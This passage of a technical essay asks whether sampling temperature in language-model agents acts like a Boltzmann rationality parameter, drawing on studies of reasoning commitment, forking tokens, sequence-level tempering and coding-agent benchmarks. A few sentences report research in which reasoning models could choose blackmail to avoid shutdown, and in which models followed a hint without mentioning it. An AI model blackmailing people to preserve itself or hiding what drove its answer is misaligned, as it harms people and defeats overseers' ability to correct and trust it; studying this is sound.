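A cheaper method would be to take one logged step and read the probabilities at the token that selects the tool. Suppose that in 70% of samples the coding agent's reasoning comes out in favour of editing, and in the other 30% it favours running the tests. The tool token then follows the reasoning 99% of the time. The true probability of editing is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

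But in a single log, the tool token has a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, depending on which reasoning happened to precede it. The log-odds are therefore 4.6 or −4.6, while the correct figure is 0.83. If we treated the log-odds from a single log as β times a difference in value, we would overstate the strength of the agent's preference more than fivefold, and 30% of the time we would also get its direction wrong.

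Changing T at the tool token alone has almost no effect, because the preceding text already contains the choice. The table compares this with a Boltzmann model that matches the agent at T = 1 and sets β to 1/T.

| T at the tool token only | Actual P(edit) | Boltzmann prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 1 |

If T is zero for the tool token alone, the agent always picks the action its reasoning settled on, but it still edits only 70% of the time because the reasoning itself is random. Normally T applies to the reasoning tokens too, so lowering it for the whole step could change the 70%. The size and direction of that change can't be worked out from the tool token's probabilities, only by rerunning the agent at each temperature.

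Averaging the action's probability at the tool token across samples, instead of counting how often the action is chosen, also gives a valid estimate. In the example, this reduces the variance, and therefore the number of samples needed, by only 5%, because most of the variation comes from differences in reasoning between samples.

There is evidence that the last tokens lose information in practice. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested vision-language models on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. For the cases where a model answered yes, he measured how well the uncertainty in its answer token separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning scored 0.899, and the version that reasoned first scored 0.492. Another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B, still scored 0.716, so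 the loss depends on how developers trained the model. All of these runs used greedy decoding, and Singal leaves open whether sampling would restore the signal. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found a related effect in text models, where written reasoning generally makes the output distribution more concentrated.

Using the probabilities of the response's first token, before any reasoning, is no better. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared these probabilities on multiple-choice questions with the answers that instruction-tuned models then wrote, and found that the two matched poorly.

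### The belief-action gap study

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed an agent's choice through its reasoning and also fitted a Boltzmann model to its actions. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, sampling at T = 0.7. It had to cross a 9 × 9 grid, drawn in text, and fetch a key to get through a locked door to the goal. At each step it could move left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 200 trajectories with 3,194 decisions.

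This setting suits the Boltzmann model very well because moves have deterministic effects, a planner can compute the best ones, and each action is a single word. The agent saw the current grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves, so past mistakes could affect its choices only by changing its position.

To find when the agent settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues took 95 of the trajectories, containing 1,276 decisions, and cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision. At each cut, they added text that forced an immediate answer, then compared the logits of the four direction words. The probability of the move that the agent eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the final quarter. Some rise is inevitable because the measure follows whichever move the agent went on to make, so the timing is more informative. The researchers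 define commitment as the earliest cut after which the leading move never changes again, and the median commitment came 0.49 of the way through the reasoning.

The leading move changed six times on average before the agent committed. Even when the forced answer gave the eventual move a probability above 0.9, the leading move still changed later 9% of the time. The agent usually committed before announcing its choice. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also find a sentence that stated the final choice, and the forced answer had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

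These forced answers measure what the model would do if it had to stop thinking, which is different from P(a|s). Before any reasoning, they lean heavily towards one direction. At that point, the average forced probability of the move the agent eventually made was 0.66 when it went right and 0.14 when it went up or down. To estimate the probability of a move from any of these points, one would have to let the model finish its reasoning many times.

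The researchers then tested whether the reasoning determines the move. In 396 trials, they took the prompt from one decision and attached the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. In the forced answer, the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to got an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on how much reasoning was used, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that the prompt had originally led to. Adding one sentence that said the second most likely move was correct changed the leading move every time when the eventual move's probability was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the leading move in 9.6% of cases.

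*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with such transplants. It studied reasoning models in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had small, unstable effects on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. The two studies are probably compatible, because Okcu and colleagues forced an answer straight after the inserted text, whereas Macar and colleagues let the model continue, and it often ignored or overwrote a sentence that didn't fit. The transplants therefore show that the move depends strongly on the text just before it, but not how often an agent would stick to an inserted idea if it could reconsider.

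Okcu and colleagues used a Boltzmann model to predict an agent's moves. They gave each state a value, computed as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations in that state. The probability of each move was a softmax over the values of the four states the agent could move to, with β fixed at 1. They fitted the weights to the agent's moves and tested the model on states not used in the fitting. The model predicted 29.2% of the moves the agent made when forced to answer without reasoning, and 45.2% of the moves it made after reasoning. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25%.

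The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the moves without reasoning were much more lopsided. If one direction dominated, always guessing it would beat 25% and might even beat the fitted model. The 45.2% is a weak result, but it does not by itself show that the Boltzmann form is wrong. The agent samples, so it can make different moves in the same state. If it makes its most common move on 60% of its visits to a state, no rule based on the state alone can be right more than 60% of the time there. The percentages also measure only how often the top-ranked move was correct, so they do not test the probabilities the model gave to the other moves.

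In a separate four-room grid, the researchers replaced the agent's moves with those of an optimal planner and fitted the same kind of model to the same activations. The model's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the activations contain enough information for it to describe an agent that takes the shortest route. It describes the real agent less well partly because that agent, unlike the planner, is not perfectly consistent.

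The belief-action gap in the paper's title combines these fitted values with an estimate of where the agent believes it is. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position, the key and the door from the activations. The gap is the value the agent loses by making its actual move instead of the best single move given this estimate. It averaged 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. Meanwhile, the probes' accuracy at finding the exact position in unseen states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings actions more in line with the available information without sharpening the estimate of the state. A drop in the gap is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret because the two averages rest on separately fitted value functions, each with its own scale.

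Questioning the language model gives more direct evidence. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The Boltzmann model assumes mistakes of this kind. But three cases are very few, and a correct answer doesn't mean that the language model used the fact when it chose the move.

Okcu and colleagues stress that their results come from one simple, deterministic world. They also say that probes show what can be decoded from a network, which may differ from what it believes. Their fitted values, they add, are an inferred pattern of preference, not the model's true value function. A one-step model of this kind could easily do worse for the coding agent, whose actions are long texts with uncertain results.

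### Forking tokens

If an agent settles on its action partway through its reasoning, some of the tokens there must matter more than others. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. To find these tokens, they went through one GPT-3.5 response position by position. For every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, they generated 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. They then tested statistically for sudden changes in the distribution of answers along the response. The analysis used about a million tokens per response, so they limited it to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

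One question required the model to identify an actress. For the first part of the response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome. After the model wrote "Mia", the start of the wrong name, nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token, but an analyst who looked only at the last token would have found close to 100%.

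The frequency of forks depended on the task. The share of responses with at least one sudden change was zero for tracking coin flips, 27% for school mathematics, 43% for a broad knowledge test and 63% for joining the last letters of names. Some forks were at tokens that looked trivial, such as an opening bracket. In a physics question, the fork came when the model wrote out its answer. The digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%, although the formula in the previous sentence gave 8.9. The coding agent example assumed that the tool token follows the reasoning 99% of the time. It often will, but the physics question shows that the mistake sometimes happens in the last few tokens.

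With thirty continuations, the standard error of a probability near 0.5 is about 9 percentage points. In their 2026 follow-up, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues resampled up to 1,000 times per token and found that most of the apparent fluctuation was sampling noise. The true curves were flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp jumps. Forks are therefore real, but an analyst who sees a jump in a small sample should rerun that part with more samples before drawing conclusions. Resampling only at every sixteenth token saves money but tends to miss the forks. These results come from two eight-billion-parameter models answering multiple-choice questions.

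Finding forks from the token probabilities in a single run would take much less computation than resampling. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, look for sudden rises in the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. They report that these rises are a useful guide to the points where a model makes a real decision, such as the choice of a proof strategy. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to pick branching points, and reports that 83% of them on one set of competition problems fell within or right after a key reasoning step. But entropy is also high in the "At", "After" and "Now" example, where the choice makes no difference. Entropy can therefore help in choosing where to resample, but resampling is still needed to tell whether a token was a fork.

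Even an ordinary word or comma can lead a model to a wrong answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a mathematics problem in which a small Llama model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left the birthday host out of the calculation. When the researchers reduced the model's built-in preference for frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. They offer this and two similar cases as illustrations and don't claim to have shown that the single token caused the difference.

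Some decisions develop gradually over a response rather than at one identifiable point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and selected responses in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They added the opening sentences of each response to a prompt without the hint and resampled from there. As they included more sentences, the hinted answer became more common, usually gradually, and no single sentence marked the moment of choice. In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, sentences that set out a plan had more influence than other kinds, while sentences about self-preservation had almost none. This matters when inferring an agent's goal from its stated reasons.

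Forks also help explain why no fixed rule converts T to β. The decoder applies the same T to every token, but only some of the tokens affect which action the agent takes. If the coding agent's choice depends on a single word with a probability of 0.55 against 0.45 for the alternative, lowering T to 0.5 raises the word's probability only to 0.60. If the word starts with a probability of 0.9, the same change raises it to 0.99. Two decisions in the same run can therefore respond very differently to T, even if the agent would make both equally reliably at T = 1.

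## Comparing token temperature with randomness over whole plans

T affects some actions much more than others, but it could still control how much an agent's complete plans vary from run to run. The Boltzmann model can also describe choice among whole plans, and a low T would then correspond to a high β if lowering T sharpened the distribution over those plans. But the software sharpens one next-token distribution at a time, and the combined effect on a whole text can be uneven or even the reverse of what the user wanted.

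Suppose for now that the coding agent writes its whole plan as one text before it calls any tool, and that each possible text is a different plan.

### One normaliser or many

Let α be 1/T, so that T = 0.5 means squaring probabilities. Sequence-level tempering raises the probability of each complete text y to the power α and divides by a single number, Z:

P_seq(y) = p(y)^α / Z, where Z = Σ p(y′)^α over all possible texts y′

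Token-wise tempering, which is what ordinary sampling does, raises the probability of each token to the power α and divides by a normaliser at every position:

P_tok(y) = p(y)^α / (z₁ × z₂ × z₃ × …)

Here z₁ is the sum of the powered probabilities of all the tokens that could come first, z₂ is the same sum for the second position given the first token, and so on. The two formulas have the same numerator. But z₂ depends on the first token and z₃ on the first two, so the product of the normalisers can differ between texts, whereas Z is the same for all of them. The two rules agree only if the product is the same for every text. This is always true at T = 1, where every normaliser is 1. It would also be true for texts of a fixed length if no token's probability depended on earlier tokens, but in a language model those probabilities do.

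Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, called the token-wise rule myopic because it rescales the next token's probabilities without regard to the full sequence. Developers use this rule because computing Z would require summing over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of a thousand tokens.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every text is two tokens long. The first token is a with probability 0.6. The second is a with probability 0.9 after a and 0.5 after b. The table sets α to 2.

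| Text | p | p² | Sequence-level | Product of normalisers | Token-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.2916 | 0.777 | 0.52 × 0.82 = 0.426 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.010 | 0.52 × 0.82 = 0.426 | 0.008 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.107 | 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.260 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.107 | 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.260 | 0.154 |

Texts that start with b have a total probability of 0.4 before tempering. Sequence-level tempering cuts this to 0.213, but token-wise tempering cuts it only to 0.308. After b, the two possible second tokens are equally likely, so neither text that starts with b can be very probable. After a, one text gets nearly all the probability. Token-wise tempering adjusts the first token's probabilities using only 0.6 and 0.4, without accounting for the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

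Tomihari and Sato give an exact formula for the gap. For each candidate token, take every possible continuation, raise its probability to the power α and add up the results. Call this sum S. Then

sequence-level odds of a over b = token-wise odds × S(a) / S(b)

When α is 2, S is the chance that two independent continuations are identical. It is 0.82 after a and 0.5 after b, so the correction is 0.82/0.5 = 1.64, which raises the token-wise odds of 2.25 to sequence-level odds of 3.69. The correction can be much larger in longer texts. If b led to twenty more coin tosses than a, the correction would be 2²⁰, or about a million.

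In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive the same sum as a factor that could be applied at each token. They describe sequence-level tempering as token-wise tempering with a correction for the tokens that may follow. The two rules are the same at the last token because no tokens follow it.

### How a lower T can make whole texts more random

For a single draw, lowering T never increases entropy, a measure of randomness in which a fair coin toss counts as one bit. The same is true of sequence-level tempering, because it treats the whole text as a single draw. Mattei and Loureiro show by counter-example that with token-wise tempering, lowering T can increase the entropy of the whole text.

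Their toy model also writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.01 after a 0, and with probability 0.51 after a 1. For the coding agent, a first token of 1 could mean that it runs the tests first and is then unsure what to do next. A first token of 0 could mean that it edits at once and then nearly always writes the same patch. These parameters give the following entropies.

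| T | P(first token is 1) | Entropy, token-wise (bits) | Entropy, sequence-level (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 1.549 | 1.549 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 1.519 | 1.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 1.553 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 0.690 | 1.509 | less than 0.001 |

Between T = 1 and T = 0.5, the token-wise entropy falls because the last bit of doubt after a 0 disappears. Between 0.5 and 0.1, it rises above its starting value. The first token is now 1 more often, and a 1 leads to the uncertain part of the model. Below that, even the choice after a 1 starts to settle, and the entropy falls again. (The paper's own sentence about the cause has the two branches the wrong way round.)

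As T approaches zero, the token-wise rule always writes 1 and then 1, a text with a probability of only 0.26 in the original model. The sequence-level rule settles on the most probable text, 0 and then 0, which has a probability of 0.485. Shih and colleagues note more generally that greedy decoding need not produce the most probable text.

The rise in this example is only 0.034 bits, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether real language models behave this way. The effect can be much larger in principle. Suppose that at T = 1 the coding agent runs the tests first with probability 0.6 and then makes ten further choices, each between two equally likely tokens. Otherwise it edits at once and always writes the same patch. The entropy of its texts is 6.97 bits at T = 1, 7.81 bits at T = 0.5 and 9.35 bits at T = 0.2. Lowering T can't break an exact tie, so it only sends more runs to the branch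 with the ties. Real choices are rarely tied exactly, and a low enough T would make them nearly deterministic, but the entropy of an agent with many nearly even choices could still rise as T falls over the range of temperatures people use.

An analyst who finds T = 0.2 in a configuration file therefore can't assume that the agent's plans varied less than they would have at T = 1.

### Three equally good plans

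The Boltzmann model has this problem too. The route-level and action-level rules that Ziebart and colleagues tried on taxi drivers can assign different probabilities to the same route, even when every option is equally good.

Suppose the coding agent has three equally valuable plans for repairing the invoice bug. In two of them, it runs the tests first, then either corrects the loop or replaces it with a built-in sum. In the third, it edits at once. A softmax over whole plans gives each plan a probability of 1/3. With a softmax over actions, the agent first chooses between running the tests and editing. Both lead to equally good results, so each has a probability of 1/2, and the two plans that begin with the tests get 1/4 each. These probabilities are the same for every β, because β only multiplies differences in value and the plans are equally valuable.

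A language model that writes each of the three plans with probability 1/3 at T = 1 runs the tests first with probability 2/3. Lowering the token temperature to T = 1/2 squares the odds of running the tests first, from 2:1 to 4:1.

| | Run tests, correct loop | Run tests, replace loop | Edit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann over whole plans, any β | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Boltzmann over actions, any β | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
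| Language model, T = 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Language model, T = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Language model, T = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The action-level Boltzmann model gives the plan whose first step no other plan shares more probability than an even split would, while the language model at T = 0.5 gives it less. If the plans have equal values, no β in either Boltzmann model reproduces the row for T = 0.5.

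The difference matters when an analyst infers an agent's goal from its log. Suppose the agent edited at once, and an agent trying to close the ticket would do this 60% of the time. With even prior odds, the probability that the agent's goal was to close the ticket is 0.55 if the analyst models a repairing agent with the action-level rule and 0.64 with the plan-level rule. If the repairing agent is really the language model at T = 0.5, the correct probability is 0.75.

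An analyst can make the action-level rule agree with the plan-level one by using soft values, which reflect the number of good ways to continue as well as the quality of the best one. Running the tests then gets twice the weight of editing. But the plan-level rule depends on how the analyst counts plans. If correcting the loop and replacing it are the same repair, there are only two plans, and the probability of editing immediately should be 1/2.

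Shih and colleagues give the example of a household task in which a language model answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door", each with probability 0.3, and something irrelevant the rest of the time. A user might lower T to get rid of the irrelevant answers. If we treat those answers as a single text, setting T = 0.5 reduces them from 10% to about 2%. But "close door" also falls, from 30% to 20%, because the other two commands share a first token. Sequence-level tempering would keep the three commands equally likely.

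They also tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they fine-tuned so that ordinary sampling would approximate sequence-level tempering at a temperature of 0.95. The models answered multiple-choice analogies in which three of the four options began with the same word. With greedy decoding, fine-tuning raised the largest version's accuracy from 29.0% to 31.7% and the medium version's from 26.4% to 27.5%, but lowered the small version's from 27.5% to 23.0%. These results are too mixed to show how much shared first words matter in practice.

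### Sampling from the sequence-level distribution

Although nobody can compute Z, it is possible to draw texts from approximately the right distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*, use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for distributions with an unknown normaliser. Their best results on reasoning problems came from α = 4, with these steps:

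1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, using ordinary sampling at T = 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and let the model rewrite everything from there on, again at T = 0.25.
3. Accept or reject the new version by the rule below. If the rule rejects it, keep the old version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten attempts, then return to step 1 for the next block.

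The probability of accepting the new version is

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

Here q(new | old) is the probability that step 2 turns the old text into the new one. The q terms correct for the method proposing some texts more often than others. Z appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

The accepted texts follow the sequence-level distribution exactly only in the limit of many attempts. Karan and Du warn that the number of attempts required can grow exponentially with the length of the text in bad cases. In their tests, accuracy stopped improving after about ten attempts per block. They estimate that on competition mathematics the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

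Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated rewriting with a direct estimate of the correction factor, S. Their method takes the eight most likely candidates for the next piece of text, samples eight continuations of each, and estimates S from the continuations' probabilities. It then draws a candidate with weight p^α × S. On a mathematics benchmark, this cut one model's time per problem from 2.5 to 0.22 minutes.

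Their toy example shows why the correction can help a model reason. Asked for 2 + 2, a model guesses 60% of the time and plans a calculation 40% of the time. Guessing gives the right answer 55% of the time, and planning 95% of the time. At T = 0.25, the model plans in only 16.5% of runs under the token-wise rule, because guessing is more likely at the first token. Under the sequence-level rule, it plans in about 55% of runs. The model answers correctly 71% of the time with ordinary sampling, 74% with the token-wise rule and 86% with the sequence-level rule.

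The next table shows the percentage of problems that real models solved on one attempt. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. The last model in the table had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Model | Benchmark | T = 1 | Token-wise, T = 0.25 | Karan and Du's method | Ji and colleagues' method |
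|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 33.3 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | MATH500 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 49.4 | 50.2 |

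The sequence-level methods usually beat a low T, but lowering T alone often gives most of the gain over ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it gave 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Karan and Du gained. A low T sometimes did better than the sequence-level methods. DeepSeek-Math-7B did best on GPQA with token-wise tempering, and in Karan and Du's test of general helpfulness, a Phi-3.5 model scored 18.15 with a low T and 17.65 with their sampler.

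The last row may be the most relevant to agents, since developers usually train them with reinforcement learning. There, lowering T reduced the model's score by eight points, while the sequence-level methods barely changed it. But Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues evaluated the same model on a sample of the same benchmark and found that lowering T to 0.25 made no difference. Differences in evaluation may explain the disagreement, so the eight-point drop needs more support before anyone relies on it.

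It is also unclear how much of the gains come from finding more probable texts. Tomihari and Sato ran Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got 71.4% on MATH500, compared with 68.3% for the token-wise rule at the same α. But the token-wise rule had a slightly higher average log-probability per token, at −0.061 compared with −0.077. This difference in log-probability is about as large as the variation between random seeds, and an average per token is not the probability of a whole text. Still, one would have expected the sampler that targets probable texts to have the higher average.

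All of these tests used single responses, and Ji and colleagues list agents as future work. With a tool-using agent, Karan and Du's method would have to undo and repeat tool calls every time it rewrote the text from an earlier point. That is feasible when the tool runs tests in a sandbox, but not when it sends an email.

### Training a model to be sharper

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues avoid the sampler's extra computation by training a model on its own answers, weighted so that the model moves towards the sequence-level distribution. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 73.3% of their MATH500 problems at T = 1, up from 50.3%.

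They also measured how much the training had sharpened the individual next-token distributions. At each position, they fitted a line that predicts the trained model's log-probabilities from the original model's. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and a slope of 4 would mean that the trained model at T = 1 matches the original at T = 0.25. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a larger teacher model and α = 4, the median slope was 2.02 on texts written by the trained model and 1.21 on texts written by the original model.

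So T = 1 in a configuration file can mean quite different things for two versions of one model. An analyst can't correct for this by converting one temperature into another, because the amount of sharpening depends on the text the model is continuing.

### Why probable texts are not the same as good plans

If a developer could run the coding agent with exact sequence-level tempering, the temperature would control randomness over whole texts, and lowering it would always reduce that randomness. The temperature still would not be the Boltzmann model's β, because tempering favours texts that were already probable, whether or not they lead to a good outcome.

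In the earlier example of KL-regularised training, halving T made the agent less likely to take the better action, because the worse one was more probable to begin with. Sequence-level tempering is equivalent to raising β only in special cases, such as when that training reaches its optimum and the reference model gives every text the same probability.

Tomihari and Sato directly tested the difference between probability and quality. They ran Karan and Du's sampler on a network with random weights, whose probabilities have nothing to do with mathematics. The sampler raised the average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero. They also made up rewards for a trained model's answers, with some rewards rising with log-probability and others falling. The gain from the sampler grew roughly in line with the covariance between the reward and the log-probability.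 The accuracy gains on mathematics and programming are therefore evidence that these models tend to give correct answers higher probability than wrong ones, but not that the same holds for an agent's plans, let alone that probability measures how well a plan serves the agent's goal.

Treating each text as a different plan fails for the same reason that counting each wording as an action did, since many texts can express the same plan. Suppose the agent that runs the tests first with probability 0.6 and then makes ten evenly balanced choices uses those choices only to phrase its comments. It then has just two plans. If we square the probability of each plan and rescale, it runs the tests first 69% of the time. Token-wise tempering at T = 0.5 is myopic, but here it matches this softmax over plans, also giving 69%, because the first token decides the plan. Sequence-level tempering gives 0.2%,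 because it squares the probability of each of the 1,024 phrasings separately.

A tool-using agent raises a further difficulty because some of the text in its trajectory comes from the environment. Suppose the tests are equally likely to pass or fail, and we raise the probability of the whole trajectory, including the test runner's reply, to the power α = 2. Running the tests would then lose half its weight relative to an action with a predictable reply. The agent would be less likely to run the tests because it couldn't predict the result, even though that uncertainty is the main reason to run them. A sequence-level rule for an agent should therefore raise only the probabilities of the agent's own tokens to a power and leave those of the replies unchanged.

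## Testing an agent at several temperatures

If T = 1/β, an agent's choices should change in a predictable way when somebody changes T, and an analyst who can rerun the agent can check whether they do. Suppose the logits are k times the values of the actions, as the Boltzmann reading requires. Then for any two actions a and b,

log(P(a) / P(b)) = k × (Q(a) − Q(b)) / T

Halving T doubles the log-odds as long as k and the values stay fixed, so the analyst doesn't need to know them. If the coding agent edits rather than runs the tests 60% of the time at T = 1, it should edit about 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and 55% of the time at T = 2.

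### The log-odds test

1. Choose a state in which the agent takes at least two different actions fairly often. Save its context and files exactly as they stood.
2. Resample the whole step, including the reasoning, at three or more temperatures, and count the actions. Two temperatures are too few, because a straight line fits any two points.
3. Plot the log-odds of one action over the other against 1/T, with error bars.
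4. Compare the points with a straight line through the origin.

The analyst has to keep the state fixed because T also affects which states an agent reaches. If the analyst ran the whole task at each temperature, the agent would often face different options by its third step. The analyst should also turn off cut-offs such as top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability p. If the software applies top-p after T, it removes more tokens at low temperatures, so the available actions differ between temperatures.

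The number of samples needed depends on how the agent's choices split between the two options. Suppose T has no effect on the agent. With a 60/40 split, the analyst needs about 1,000 samples at each of T = 1 and T = 0.5 to have an 80% chance of rejecting the Boltzmann prediction at the 5% significance level. With an 80/20 split, about 130 at each temperature are enough, because the predicted change in log-odds is much larger.

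The table gives the log-odds of editing rather than running the tests for three invented agents, all of which edit 60% of the time at T = 1.

| Agent | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Plot against 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.81 | Straight, through the origin |
| Ten wordings for editing, one for running the tests | 1.35 | 0.41 | −1.49 | Straight, with an intercept of 2.30 |
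| Two lines of reasoning | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 | Curved |

The second agent, whose preference reversed because its edits were spread over many wordings, has log-odds of 2.30 − 1.90/T. The intercept is the log of 10, the number of wordings for editing. A Boltzmann agent would choose evenly at infinite temperature (1/T = 0), so a non-zero intercept suggests that one action has an advantage that does not depend on T. An analyst could still describe this agent with a softmax by giving each action a fixed extra weight. In a real test, though, the intercept is an extrapolation and shouldn't be read as a count of wordings.

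The third agent follows one of two lines of reasoning, equally often. It edits 90% of the time after one and 30% of the time after the other. Lowering T makes the final choice after each line more consistent, but the two lines stay equally likely, so the log-odds of editing rise and then fall. With curvature like this, the effect of T on the choice depends on the starting temperature, so no single k converts 1/T into β.

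A reversal, in which the log-odds change sign, is the most damaging result because no positive β can reverse a preference when values are fixed. It therefore rules out every conversion from T to a positive β, whereas curvature or an intercept might mean only that β depends on T in some way other than 1/T.

An analyst who sees no reversal but suspects some other conversion can test for one with three actions, a, b and c. Under any Boltzmann model with fixed values, the log-odds of a over b divided by the log-odds of b over c equals the difference in value between a and b divided by the difference between b and c, so this ratio is the same at every temperature.

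A straight line through the origin is weak evidence about an agent's goal. As the log-probability example showed, the sampling formula guarantees this result for an agent whose actions are single tokens, whatever its goal. The line shows that T acts like 1/β in that state, but connecting it to a goal requires independent estimates of the actions' values.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Success rates on whole tasks allow a less direct test. If T were 1/β, T = 0 would mean perfect choice. If value were also the chance of solving the task, an agent would solve at least as many tasks at T = 0 as at any other temperature.

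In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents at T = 0 and at each model's recommended temperature. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. The three models were Qwen3-32B, a version of it fine-tuned for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model worked inside two scaffolds, the programs that carry out its tool calls. These were nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal scaffold, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. The researchers ran every combination of model and scaffold ten times at each temperature, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

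The table shows the mean percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended T | Solved at recommended T | Solved at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
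| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

DeepSWE-preview's solve rate was 11 points lower at T = 0 in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other. Both differences are much too large to be noise. Devstral-2 showed no significant change, but its recommended temperature of 0.2 is already close to zero, so there was little room for one. Qwen3-32B's drop of 1.6 points on R2E-Gym is about 2.2 standard errors, which is borderline.

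The spread between runs did not shrink at T = 0 in any of the six combinations, and in four it was larger. With only ten runs each, these standard deviations are rough, so the increases may not be real. But a deterministic agent would have had no spread. For Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym, the standard deviation at T = 0 was 1.8 points, close to the 1.86 points expected if every task were an independent draw with a 22.3% chance of success.

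Anyone who compares temperatures by benchmark score has to allow for this spread. The scores of single runs at the same setting differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points from lowest to highest. To detect a difference of Δ between two settings with 80% power, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 runs per setting and a one-point difference takes 36.

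The researchers also compared trajectories token by token to find where two runs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at T = 1.0 and token 56 at T = 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at T = 1.0 and token 32 at T = 0. At both temperatures, the runs nearly always diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

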